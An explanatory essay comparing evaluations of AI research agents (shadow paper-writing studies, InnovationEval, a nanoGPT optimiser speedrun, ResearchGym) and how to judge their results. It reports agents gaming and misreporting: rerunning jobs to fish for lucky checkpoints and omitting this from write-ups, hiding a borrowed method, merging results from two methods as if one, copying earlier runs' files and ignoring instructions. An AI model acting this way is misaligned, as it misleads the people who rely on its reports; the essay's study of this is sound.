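Nguyen's main objection was to the tabular agent's reasoning. The agent had tested a few of the model's internal signals, such as attention patterns and gradients, and found that none gave a useful warning. Nguyen agreed from experience that those signals don't work. But the agent then claimed that no internal signal could work, which Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy.

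The agent's paper also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions, and reported that it beat two established detectors on artificial shifts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on these shifts but 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen found the alarm almost identical to existing methods. The agent had rewritten one of the rival detectors from scratch instead of using its public code, so even the comparison on artificial shifts was uncertain.

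Africa objected to the way the personas agent chose and measured traits. It picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason. It trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting such words in the model's output. A model could therefore score well by learning only the vocabulary.

One of the agent's results did interest Africa. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

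Some of the faults can be spotted without expert judgment. Both papers ran to a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The personas paper had no charts in its main text, compared with 15 in the human original, and it cited 16 works, compared with 52. The tabular paper cited 36 works, compared with 69 in its original.

### Five ways the agents failed

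Kirgis and colleagues traced the rejections to five recurring problems in the logs.

The agents had poor judgment about what makes research publishable. They treated negative results from small or artificial datasets as substantial findings. Their own reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. In their final reports, both agents cited the Stanford Agentic Reviewer's recommendations to accept early drafts, although the other reviewing tools were far more critical.

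The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Their reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it caught many of the flaws that the experts later found, such as the personas agent hand-picking its traits. But it listed the serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. By the end, the reviewer was complaining about a 40-line passage in the personas paper that was full of hedges against objections from imaginary reviewers.

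Kirgis and colleagues see a possible gap between an agent's ability to produce research and its ability to judge research. If AI reviewers can judge research reliably, developers could use them to train better research agents. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Giving the same reviewer the two human papers would have been a simple check.

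The agents rarely started over. They reran experiments and added checks, but neither abandoned its approach after the first day. The scaffold allowed them to give the question to a new subagent whose context did not include the failed attempts. They rarely did this, though they routinely used subagents for other work.

The agents managed their time and money badly. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues think agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

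Finally, the agents stopped following instructions as the project went on. Both acknowledged the exploration rule early but later ignored it. Only one used its refine.ink credit, although this was the best reviewing tool available.

These problems overlap. When the personas agent stopped exploring after 5 hours, it broke an instruction, misused its time and showed poor judgment. Fixing one problem might therefore fix several, and the list doesn't show which one mattered most.

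The study's coauthors also disagree about the underlying cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see faulty reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", which means holding on to an early conclusion despite later evidence. This matters because each cause needs a different remedy. One test would be to stop a run after the first day and give the failed results and the remaining budget to a new agent. Lock-in would be the more likely explanation if the new agent found a better approach, and a lack of creativity would be more likely if it proposed the same experiments again.

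### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

The failures could have been specific to Opus 4.8 or to OpenClaw, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. They used the "ultra" setting, which coordinates several agents. If the agent stopped early, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper, then gave the agent that review and had it continue working.

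The result was similar. The experiments were again too small, the agent found nothing new, and the draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. The agent recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly. It did better than the OpenClaw agents in one respect, finding and using a dataset with a real distribution shift where they had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

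The agent made the opposite budgeting mistake to the earlier one, spending its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it began to scale up a candidate solution, and it had a few hundred dollars left for writing.

The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures. It is weaker evidence on whether a larger budget would have helped. The two Opus agents had money left, so more money probably would not have helped them, but GPT-5.6 Sol ran out before it could test its solution properly. The team also spent less time refining the Codex setup, and the published expert reviews cover only the two Opus papers.

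### How far the conclusion holds

Two failures rule out only a success rate above 78%, as calculated earlier, so the study can't establish that agents never succeed at such work. Its claim about why these agents failed is stronger, but it depends on the graders, the setup and the team's reading of the logs.

The graders were not blind, and they were coauthors of both the evaluation and the original papers. Stephan Rabanser, an author of the tabular paper, was also on the core team that designed the evaluation. In a side note to the review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Critics of this method would expect this kind of preference for one's own approach, although Africa marked the comment as one to leave out of a formal review.

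Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor and invite other experts to judge them. The evidence mostly supports their assessment. Anyone can confirm that six failed signals don't prove a general claim, and the AI reviewers, which had not written a rival paper, raised many of the same objections. A blind grader might have given a 3 instead of a 2, but probably would not have recommended acceptance.

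The study also had no human baseline. The original authors worked on their papers for months and used far more computing power, so it is unclear how well a skilled researcher would have done in six days. The team points out that the agents worked on only one question from each paper and left resources unused, and that the experts objected to the quality of the experiments, not their number. This is a fair answer for the Opus runs, but it doesn't replace a human baseline.

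The scaffold's crashes are harder to dismiss. The session restarted 14 times in the tabular run and 5 times in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time, which could have contributed to the forgotten instructions. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the crashes mattered little because the two papers were of similar quality. The tabular paper did get the lower grade, but two questions and two graders are too few to tell whether the crashes were the reason.

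The design may also have encouraged weak negative papers, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this may have influenced the tabular agent, but think a human researcher would have changed course much earlier. Future studies could let the agent submit a short account of what failed, and have the experts grade its decision to stop.

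The team also told the agents that it would judge them by a NeurIPS review form. This was necessary to make the goal clear, but it may have encouraged the defensive writing that Africa disliked.

The core team states its views openly. Some of its members are known for thinking that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves into a runaway superintelligence soon. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and argued that the speed of human and organisational change will limit society's transformation more than progress in AI capabilities will. Evidence that agents struggle with open-ended research fits their view that such bottlenecks are important.

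These views could have affected which questions the team chose and what it noticed in the logs. They are less likely to have affected the budget, which was generous, or the dry runs, which were meant to help the agents succeed. The team recruited coauthors with different expectations, and says in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that it wants "adversarial collaborators" on the core team of future studies. That would be an improvement, because people who expect agents to succeed would probably look harder for faults in the scaffold.

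A comment on that essay raises a related objection, that the study measured Opus 4.8 and OpenClaw together. Keeping track of goals, managing a budget and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. The Codex run only partly addresses this, because it changed both the model and the scaffold. Running Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own scaffold would have separated their effects better.

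Publishing the materials lets outsiders check some of this. Kirgis and colleagues released the expert reviews, the survey responses and the personas agent's work. They withheld the tabular agent's paper and detailed logs because the human paper was still unpublished in August, so readers could not check the lower-graded project in the same detail.

The team plans further studies with more papers, better scaffolds and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. It left Fable 5 out of this study because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. The results describe two models from mid-2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

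### Two other case studies

The App Store experiment had a much clearer test of success, which was whether Apple published the app. Apple did, after one avoidable intervention and at a cost of about $1,000. Writing and submitting the app cost only $25. The rest went on checking whether Apple had made a decision, partly because the team had set the agent to wake every 5 minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through, without being told to, the agent began giving these checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

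Apple's approval was still a rough measure of quality. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store page had a screenshot with formatting errors. Apple also raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would respond to criticism, which the research agents handled badly.

Kirgis and colleagues see the contrast as a sign that agents handle engineering better than open-ended research. The app agent also used OpenClaw, with an older model, Opus 4.6, so the scaffold doesn't prevent all useful work. But the difficult part of the app task took 45 minutes and the next ten days were mostly waiting, so the success is weak evidence that OpenClaw can support several days of continuous research.

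Older agents often failed before research judgment became the main problem. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages such as proposing hypotheses and planning experiments, and Claude Code wrote the code and the text. Three of the four attempts failed during implementation or evaluation.

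In one of these, the agent had to combine a model of an uncertain environment with a planning method called tree search. Training was so slow that it kept hitting time limits, so the agent replaced the tree search with a simpler standard method, which removed the project's main idea. It then tested this version on a game so easy that both it and the baseline avoided every catastrophe, which made the comparison useless.

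Trehan and Chopra identified six recurring problems:

- falling back on familiar tools from the training data, even when told to use others;
- simplifying the planned method when it became difficult;
- losing track of earlier decisions;
- declaring success despite obvious failures;
- lacking practical knowledge of the field;
- designing experiments that could not answer the question.

Several of these problems resemble those in the shadow evaluations, but two differences stand out. The earlier agents exaggerated their results, with claims such as "the first ever paper" on a topic, while the Opus 4.8 agents hedged too much. The earlier agents also struggled with software that the Opus 4.8 agents handled without help. This suggests that the main obstacle is now judgment rather than engineering, although the questions, scaffolds and instructions all differed.

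The fourth project succeeded. It found that a promising way to detect attempts to bypass a model's safeguards can fail on models with stronger safety training. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper. Three AI systems and one human reviewed it, and the human gave it a borderline accept. A negative result can therefore be publishable, at least at a venue like this one, if careful experiments support it.

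People helped much more than in the shadow evaluations. Trehan and Chopra consulted people who had written earlier papers before choosing the four ideas, and they ended most of the failed experiments themselves. In the successful project, the system didn't detect that some of its output was degenerate until a person intervened. Trehan and Chopra also did two rounds of editing with Claude Code, partly to tone down overoptimistic claims. Yet on the conference's checklist they rated the experimental design, analysis and writing as at least 95% AI work. That may be accurate as a share of the labour, but it doesn't show how much the result depended on a few human decisions, which a dated list of interventions would show.

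## Combining a measurable target with close reading of the logs

In the shadow evaluations, one expert judged each paper, and a reader who doubts that expert has no score to check. Three evaluations from 2026 give the agent a score to improve, let it choose its own method, and use the logs to find out how it got its result.

### InnovationEval and the reinvention of a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, which Epoch AI built to test whether agents can invent a machine-learning technique as good as a recent human one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), published in January 2026.

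In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program may learn only that the attempt failed. SDPO also uses feedback such as error messages. The model processes its failed attempt again with this feedback in its context, and predicts what each word should have been. Training then moves the model's original predictions towards these better-informed ones. The model therefore learns which parts of the attempt were wrong, instead of receiving a single score for the whole.

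Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper, and a sandbox kept them off the internet. Each had to devise a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one, implement and test it, and decide when to stop. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, which is 300 times the allowance for one PostTrainBench run and would cost $7,500 to $9,000 at the H100 prices given earlier. An agent's score is its method's improvement over the existing method, divided by SDPO's improvement over that same method.

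On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement, but it made training much slower. A laboratory with a fixed budget can run twice as many steps if each step takes half as long, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same training time. With equal training time, and without gains that fell outside the task's rules, Sol's method achieved 15%. Epoch AI's figure for Fable 5 is 2%.

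The logs show where the excluded gains came from. When the agents struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical training jobs, and keeping the luckiest result can make a useless method appear to work. Both agents recognised in their logs that this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's omitted them. Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion, but the gains have to be removed from the score either way.

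The write-ups also made the methods look newer than they were. They described at length mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that the agents had drawn on in their reasoning. Sol's small improvement seems to have come from existing methods, so even 15% overstates how much it invented. Nobody could have learned this from the score or the write-up alone.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished its report, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its write-up never mentioned SDPO, but the log shows the model searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and presented as its main innovation a change that contributed little.

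For these models, the task had become a replication test like PaperBench, but without access to the paper. A higher score could mean better research or better recall. A reader may be able to tell from the log that an agent remembered the answer, but not what it would have invented otherwise. The results are still informative about execution, because these models knew the right idea and did not match the original SDPO result. Neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

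InnovationEval has so far used only one human invention, SDPO, so it can't establish how often agents would match human inventions in general. Epoch AI plans to repeat the evaluation with other inventions. It will have to keep using new ones, because SDPO stopped being a clean test within months of publication.

### Whether Anthropic's limits explain the 2%

Anthropic limits Fable 5's help with frontier AI research. These limits kept the model out of the shadow evaluations and could in principle also have lowered its InnovationEval score.

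When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it hid the limits. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the relevant passage of the system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safeguards. The passage lists pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design as examples of restricted work. On such requests, Anthropic would make the model less effective without telling the user, for instance by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). After researchers protested, the company made the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that developers using the API would get a reason.

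Rerouting tasks to another model can sharply lower a benchmark score. Saxton (2026), in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, describes a debugging test on which Fable 5's score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 in July. A new security filter had sent nine of the twelve tasks to another model, and the benchmark scored each of those tasks as zero.

Several facts suggest that nothing similar happened in InnovationEval. Post-training isn't among Anthropic's examples. Fable 5 also ran a long series of experiments, and its main faults, weak ideas and fishing for lucky results, were the same as Sol's. It came first in other research into model training, both in the nanoGPT study below and in the CIFAR contest that *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes. The nanoGPT work is closer to pretraining than InnovationEval is, so limits strict enough to severely weaken the model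 on InnovationEval should have hurt it on nanoGPT too.

The limits probably don't explain most of the shortfall, but they may explain some of it. A count of the requests that fell back to Opus 4.8 would resolve this, and evaluators should publish one whenever they test a model with such limits. Until that count is available, the 2% describes Fable 5 as Anthropic offers it, and the gap between 2% and 15% on one task is a poor reason to rank Sol above it.

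### The nanoGPT optimiser speedrun

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, covers 153 runs with 18 models. The task, a variant of the NanoGPT speedrun from METR's expenditure study, counts training steps instead of time. Bakouch (2026), the study's author, explained in the talk *the era of (auto) research* that contestants may change only the optimiser, the part of the program that determines how the model's weights change after each batch of text.

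Counting steps rewards better methods rather than faster code, but an optimiser can save steps by doing more calculation in each one. A better score here therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the total computation needed for training. InnovationEval, by contrast, corrected for this.

Every agent started from a program that needs 3,290 steps. The best human entry is claimed to need 2,600. Agents had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. Their one instruction was to keep lowering the number of steps without stopping to ask for help. Most models got at least three separate runs, or seeds. After about 24 hours, Prime Intellect compared the seeds and continued only the most promising one, for up to about eight days.

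The rules made it hard to win by luck. To claim a record, an agent had to train its program eight times on seeds it couldn't change, and the average error had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand claims. Prime Intellect added such rules because agents in earlier experiments had exploited the statistical test. A language model also checked every run hourly, and the team switched it off after hundreds of reports found no cheating. InnovationEval's agents could gain by rerunning a useless method, but that would rarely have worked here, which may be why nobody found any cases of it.

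The table shows the best run from each of six models. "Gap closed" is the share of the 690-step gap between the starting program and the human record that the run closed.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
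| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day. A 24-hour limit would have cut off that progress and put Sol ahead of Opus 4.8, which later overtook it in half the time. But the final scores come from runs of very different lengths. Prime Intellect reports that Fable 5 and Opus 5 lead when runs are compared at equal time, number of experiments or output tokens, so running time doesn't explain their lead.

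The percentages are less exact than they look, because the human record used as their reference comes from an entry that the contest's maintainers had not yet accepted. They had accepted the starting program at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 under Prime Intellect's stricter test. If the human entry also needed 40 more steps under that test, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap.

Another contest can produce a very different result. In NanoGPT-Bench, a related test by the startup Intology, agents took about 2.7 days to recover less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months. The two tests differ in their models, budgets and starting points, so neither percentage is a general measure of how close agents are to human researchers.

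Prime Intellect sells computing services, so it has an interest in showing that long runs on many GPUs are worthwhile. It also has its own scaffold, Prime Agent. Kimi K3 needed 44 fewer steps in Prime Agent than in Kimi Code, but runs of the same model vary too much for that difference to show that the scaffold helped. The company has published the logs and the code, so outsiders can check its account.

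### What separated good runs from poor ones

Almost every model found the same useful ideas, all similar to published methods. The agents differed in how they tested these ideas.

Noise in the contest's results makes it hard to tell whether a small change helps. The margin for claiming a record implies that the final error varies by about 0.0013 between training runs of the same program. If a change lowers the error by 0.0005 on average, a single run with the change will still have a higher error than a single run without it about 39% of the time. Averaging eight runs of each reduces this to 22%. An agent that judges every idea on one run will discard many small improvements, and the best solutions combine many such improvements.

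Weaker models repeatedly dropped whole families of methods after one run and treated crashes in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned row normalisation, a useful technique, because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments on three seeds and used eight only when the result looked promising.

The noise estimate in the instructions was slightly too high. In 62 of roughly 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs cluster near the top of the ranking. In 42, the agent also discovered that running a program twice on the same seed gives slightly different results, because GPU calculations aren't perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows about it can compare two programs on one seed and detect smaller differences with the same compute. Careful measurement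 may have caused the better results, or better models may both measure more carefully and get better results.

In good runs, the agents also rechecked old conclusions. Opus 5 retuned a setting after other changes, found that a different value now worked better, and set a new record. Kimi K3 deleted two earlier improvements that a later one had made useless. When Fable 5 could find no single change that helped, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. One late retest of this kind saved 31 steps.

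Some agents used small simulations to avoid compute-heavy experiments. Kimi K3 made one of the optimiser's internal calculations almost mathematically exact, but when it tested the change in training, the error rose from 3.28684 to 3.28895, and it went back to the less exact version. The experiment left the record unchanged, so a reader who saw only the record would not learn of it.

The agents in the shadow evaluations rarely revisited an early conclusion. The speedrun agents may have done so more often partly because they had a number to improve. In the speedrun, a successful retest lowers the step count, which gives the agent evidence that going back was worthwhile. The personas agent got no comparable reward for returning to an abandoned hypothesis. The models also differed between the studies, although Opus 4.8 took part in both and did fairly well in the speedrun.

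### ResearchGym and published papers without their methods

InnovationEval and the speedrun each have one task. *ResearchGym*, released in February 2026, has five, each rebuilt from a paper that a leading conference named as one of its best in 2025. A language model and a set of filters narrowed an initial 1,387 papers to 90, and people chose the final five.

For each paper, the builders kept the data, the evaluation code and the earlier methods that the paper's own method was meant to beat, and removed the paper's own method. They checked that the setup was fair by putting the method back and reproducing the published scores. The agent then had to devise its own method and test it on several sub-tasks, usually different datasets, one of which was the main target. It could search the web, but only for material from before October 2024, and a filter blocked 160 addresses connected with the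 papers.

The main agent was GPT-5 in a scaffold the builders wrote. It attempted each task three times, with 12 hours, $10 in model fees and one A100 GPU per attempt. The score is the agent's result divided by the paper's result, so a score of 1 means the agent matched the paper.

| Task | Mean of three runs | Best of three | One run with a hint | Supplied earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
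| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Matching images with text | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Explaining predictions about time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | No valid result | 0.96 |
| Reusing experience in reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

The last column applies the same division to the earlier methods in the starting code. An agent that submitted those methods unchanged would have averaged about 0.95, well above the best of three real attempts. On the first task, the agent scored 0.94 even though its accuracy was only 80.4%, compared with 86.8% for the supplied method and 88.0% for the paper's. On RE-Bench's normalised scale, which sets the starting solution at zero, it would have scored about −5.

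Only one of the 15 runs beat the supplied method, and the agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The three models tested, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, all date from 2025, so these scores are out of date as estimates of what agents can do.

#### The run that beat a Spotlight paper

The successful run worked on an ICML 2025 Spotlight paper. The task was to explain which moments in a time series led a model to its prediction. A good explanation picks out moments that matter, so the evaluation replaces those moments with either average values or zeros and measures how far the prediction shifts.

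With average values, the agent's method scored 0.589 and the paper's 0.463, a lead of 27%. With zeros, the agent's method scored 0.525, below both the paper's 0.602 and the supplied method's 0.573. The overall score of 1.07 averages the clear win on the first measure and the clear loss on the second. The run produced a new method that is better on one measure, but "surpassed the paper" overstates the result.

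The log also makes the achievement more convincing because it shows that the agent kept track of its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors without repeating work. Its method used the margin between possible predictions instead of the score of the winning one, and smoothed the result over noisy copies of the data. Agents in other runs on this task had similar ideas about margins but didn't succeed, which is consistent with Prime Intellect's finding that agents differ more in how they test ideas than in which ideas they have.

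#### How the other runs failed

The builders read more than 35 logs, including some from extra runs with other scaffolds and settings. They found that agents settled on an approach early and stayed with it. In over 20 runs on the first task, every method was a variation on the same recipe, under names such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA. Agents also changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell which change had helped, and they started expensive experiments before checking that the code worked.

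Many failures came from poor monitoring. One agent checked a training log six times in eight hours and noticed that it had not changed since 12:57. It decided that the program was probably slow to write its output, but training had crashed. Another agent, given a tool for running experiments in parallel, saw empty logs from three jobs, assumed the jobs had failed, and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. Agents stayed optimistic throughout. One wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average reward was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the supplied method.

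Some results were invalid. Claude Code ran two versions of a method for matching images with text. One was good at finding text but useless at finding images, and the other had the opposite problem. The agent then reported the good results from both as if they came from a single method. The score looked plausible, and only a check of how the agent had produced it revealed the problem. During early testing, another agent copied files from previous runs, so the builders separated the workspaces before the final experiments.

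Progress usually stopped after about nine hours, and giving the best runs another 12 hours and $10 didn't help, leading mostly to repeated attempts. *InnovatorBench*, a different benchmark whose software is also called ResearchGym, reports the same impatience and poor use of resources, although its agents needed over 11 hours to reach their best results. Fable 5's steady progress over eight days of the speedrun suggests that newer models can make better use of long runs, at least when they get a reliable score along the way.

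#### What the hints showed

To find out whether the agent lacked ideas or failed to carry them out, the builders gave it a short description of the paper's main idea. Even with this hint, the agent did worse than the supplied methods. In the reinforcement-learning task, it understood the idea of training a model to generate useful artificial experience, but its generator never produced any. The builders conclude that execution is a bigger obstacle than coming up with ideas.

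The table supports only part of that conclusion. Execution was clearly a problem, since agents with the right idea still lost to methods they had been given. But the results suggest that ideas mattered too. On three tasks, the single hinted run scored far above the mean of the ordinary runs, for example 0.83 against 0.17 on the tokenisation task. The hinted run was worse than the best of three ordinary runs on four tasks, but a single run should be compared with a typical run. One run per task is still weak evidence when results vary this much.

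### Reporting the best of several runs

The agent's average on ResearchGym is 0.39 for a typical run and 0.76 for the best of three. It beat the supplied method in one of 15 runs, or on one of five tasks. All four figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the higher ones will expect a much more reliable agent.

If agents are judged by their best run, those given more runs will look better than equally able agents given fewer. If results follow a bell curve, the best run will beat the average by a predictable number of standard deviations. In the speedrun, two runs of the same model and scaffold end up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. If that is the average gap, the standard deviation is about 48 steps.

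| Runs per model | Expected lead of the best run, in standard deviations | In speedrun steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 41 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 56 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 74 |

The speedrun's 24-hour results for models with three seeds are therefore about 41 steps better than a typical run, which is 6% of the gap to the human record. A model with ten seeds would gain another 33 steps over an equally capable model with three.

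The best of three runs also varies from one set of three to the next. By the same calculation, two equally good models would differ by about 40 steps on average, so Fable 5's lead of 35 steps over Opus 5 after 24 hours is no evidence that it is better. Its lead of 170 steps over Opus 4.8 is hard to attribute to chance. Fable 5 finished 194 steps ahead of Opus 5, but this lead is harder to judge because each model's final score comes from one long run, and nobody has measured how much two eight-day runs of the same model would differ.

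The best result of several can mislead for two reasons. If the scores differ because of measurement noise, the best one is too high, and the same solution will score lower when tested again. Fable 5's reruns in InnovationEval produced this kind of gain. If the runs really differ in quality, the best solution will keep its score in a new test, but the agent won't usually find one as good. The speedrun's eight-run check deals with noise in a claimed record but doesn't measure how often the agent would reach it.

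Like pass@5, the best of several runs is a useful figure for someone who can easily recognise a good result, such as a company testing new optimisers. GPT-5's three runs at a ResearchGym task cost a total of about $13 in model fees, so a user could afford them. The figure is much less useful for research without a verifier, because an expert would have to review every paper to find the good one. In either case, the evaluator should report the mean, the best result, the number of runs and their total cost.

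The human references were also selected for success. SDPO worked, and the papers in ResearchGym stood out among more than a thousand. For every such method, researchers tried others that failed and never published them. Comparing an agent's typical run with these papers therefore compares its average with the best of many human attempts. This is the right comparison for deciding whether agents can replace a whole research community, but it makes an agent look worse than it would beside one researcher with the same week and GPUs.

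### Gains and losses compared with other methods

| Evaluation | Tasks | Budget for a run | Human reference | What the logs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval | 1 | 3,000 GPU-hours | One published method | Gains from reruns, and the origin of the ideas |
| nanoGPT speedrun | 1 | Eight H200s for up to 8.7 days | A contest record | Why some models kept improving |
| ResearchGym | 5 | One A100 for 12 hours, and $10 | Five published methods | Crashed jobs, invalid results and repeated ideas |

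These designs leave the agent more decisions than a plain benchmark does. It has to choose a line of research, divide its budget and decide when a result is convincing. The logs also let the evaluator correct the score, as Epoch AI did when it cut 35% to 15%. However, these designs cover few tasks. MLS-Bench covers 140 research questions, so its results are better evidence about machine learning as a whole than results from one training method or one optimiser contest. Sol did better than Fable 5 in InnovationEval, but Fable 5 closed more than twice as much of the gap as Sol did in the speedrun, so a reader who knew only one of these results would rank them with too much confidence.

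The main advantage over a pure case study is that people who disagree about an agent can still agree on its score. They can accept that Fable 5's program trains in 2,726 steps without trusting an expert's judgment. A score also makes it practical to grade repeated runs, which allowed Prime Intellect to measure the spread between seeds.

However, the evaluator still chooses the problem and the measure of success, so a discovery that improves something else does not raise the score. The agent studying language-model personas got its best expert comment for a side result about the style of harmful answers, and that result would have scored zero in any of these three evaluations.

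## Judging whether a finding transfers to another setting

Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record in the nanoGPT speedrun, but its method in InnovationEval achieved only 2% of the human method's gain. Averaging the two figures isn't enough to predict how the model would do on a third project.

It helps to treat a result as specific to seven conditions: the model, scaffold, budget, type of task, speed of feedback, environment and grader. In the shadow evaluations, for example, expert graders rejected papers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in OpenClaw. The model had six days, $3,000 and the open web to work on open-ended questions, but no reliable score to measure its progress. Those rejections are little help in predicting how well GPT-6.2 Astra would fix software bugs overnight with automated tests to check each fix, because nearly all seven conditions differ.

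A change of setup can affect scores even on a familiar benchmark. In February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits it uses for the benchmark, and scores improved significantly. Because all three changed at once, the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

In their work on logs, Kirgis and colleagues found four reasons why a correct score may not hold in another setting. Small changes to the prompt or budget can reverse a result. A single recurring obstacle, such as pop-up windows, can block an agent that is otherwise improving. Agents can make progress on a hard task before their scores rise. A correct answer can be too poorly made to use.

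### What one case can establish

The methodologist Robert Yin distinguishes two ways of generalising. Statistical generalisation goes from a sample to the population it came from, and a case study can rarely support it. Analytic generalisation goes from a case to a theory of why the case turned out as it did, which researchers then test on other cases.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects and planning, argues that some cases are far more informative than others. In one of his examples, a clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents damaged workers' brains, so it looked for a workplace that followed all the safety rules. If workers there were harmed, workers in less careful workplaces probably were too. Flyvbjerg calls such a workplace a critical case.

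The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose an evaluator is unsure whether an agent is competent or weak at some skill, but can guess how often each kind of agent would pass a test. Dividing the probability of a result for a competent agent by its probability for a weak one gives the factor by which that result should multiply the odds that the agent is competent. The success rates below are invented for illustration.

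| Test | Competent agent succeeds | Weak agent succeeds | One success favours "competent" by | One failure favours "weak" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 95% | 40% | 2.4 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| Hard task | 30% | 5% | 6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Easy task, but the scaffold ruins 40% of runs | 57% | 24% | 2.4 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |

A failure is strong evidence that an agent lacks competence when the task was easy and the setup worked. If the scaffold often crashes, even a competent agent will fail regularly, so a failure is much less informative. Strong elicitation therefore matters most for negative findings. A success on a hard task is good evidence of competence, though not of how often the agent would succeed.

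The two research questions in the shadow evaluations were hard, so the rejections alone are weak evidence that the agents lack any particular skill. The rejections are also consistent with another agent's success in publishing an iOS app, which tested different abilities. A mistake on a simple task can be stronger evidence of a missing skill. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Checking why a run returned no answer is basic research practice that a competent researcher would rarely neglect.

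#### Generalising from a mechanism

An explanation for a grade of "reject" can be carried over to another project, unlike the grade itself. In the shadow evaluations, agents settled on an approach within a day and rarely started over. ResearchGym had found the same pattern in older models with a different scaffold. Yin calls this literal replication, where a theory predicts a similar result in a new case and the result appears.

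He also recommends looking for cases where the theory predicts a different result. If agents fail to reconsider because nothing rewards them for doing so, they should do it more often when they have a reliable score. The speedrun fits this prediction, but its task differed from the shadow evaluations in many other ways. A better test would give agents the speedrun task and hide the score until the end.

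Some mechanisms stop applying as models improve. Software problems that stopped agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't stop Opus 4.8. A mechanism is more likely to persist if it has appeared in several generations of models. Agents' tendency to commit early to one approach has done so, which is a reason to take it more seriously than any particular technical failure.

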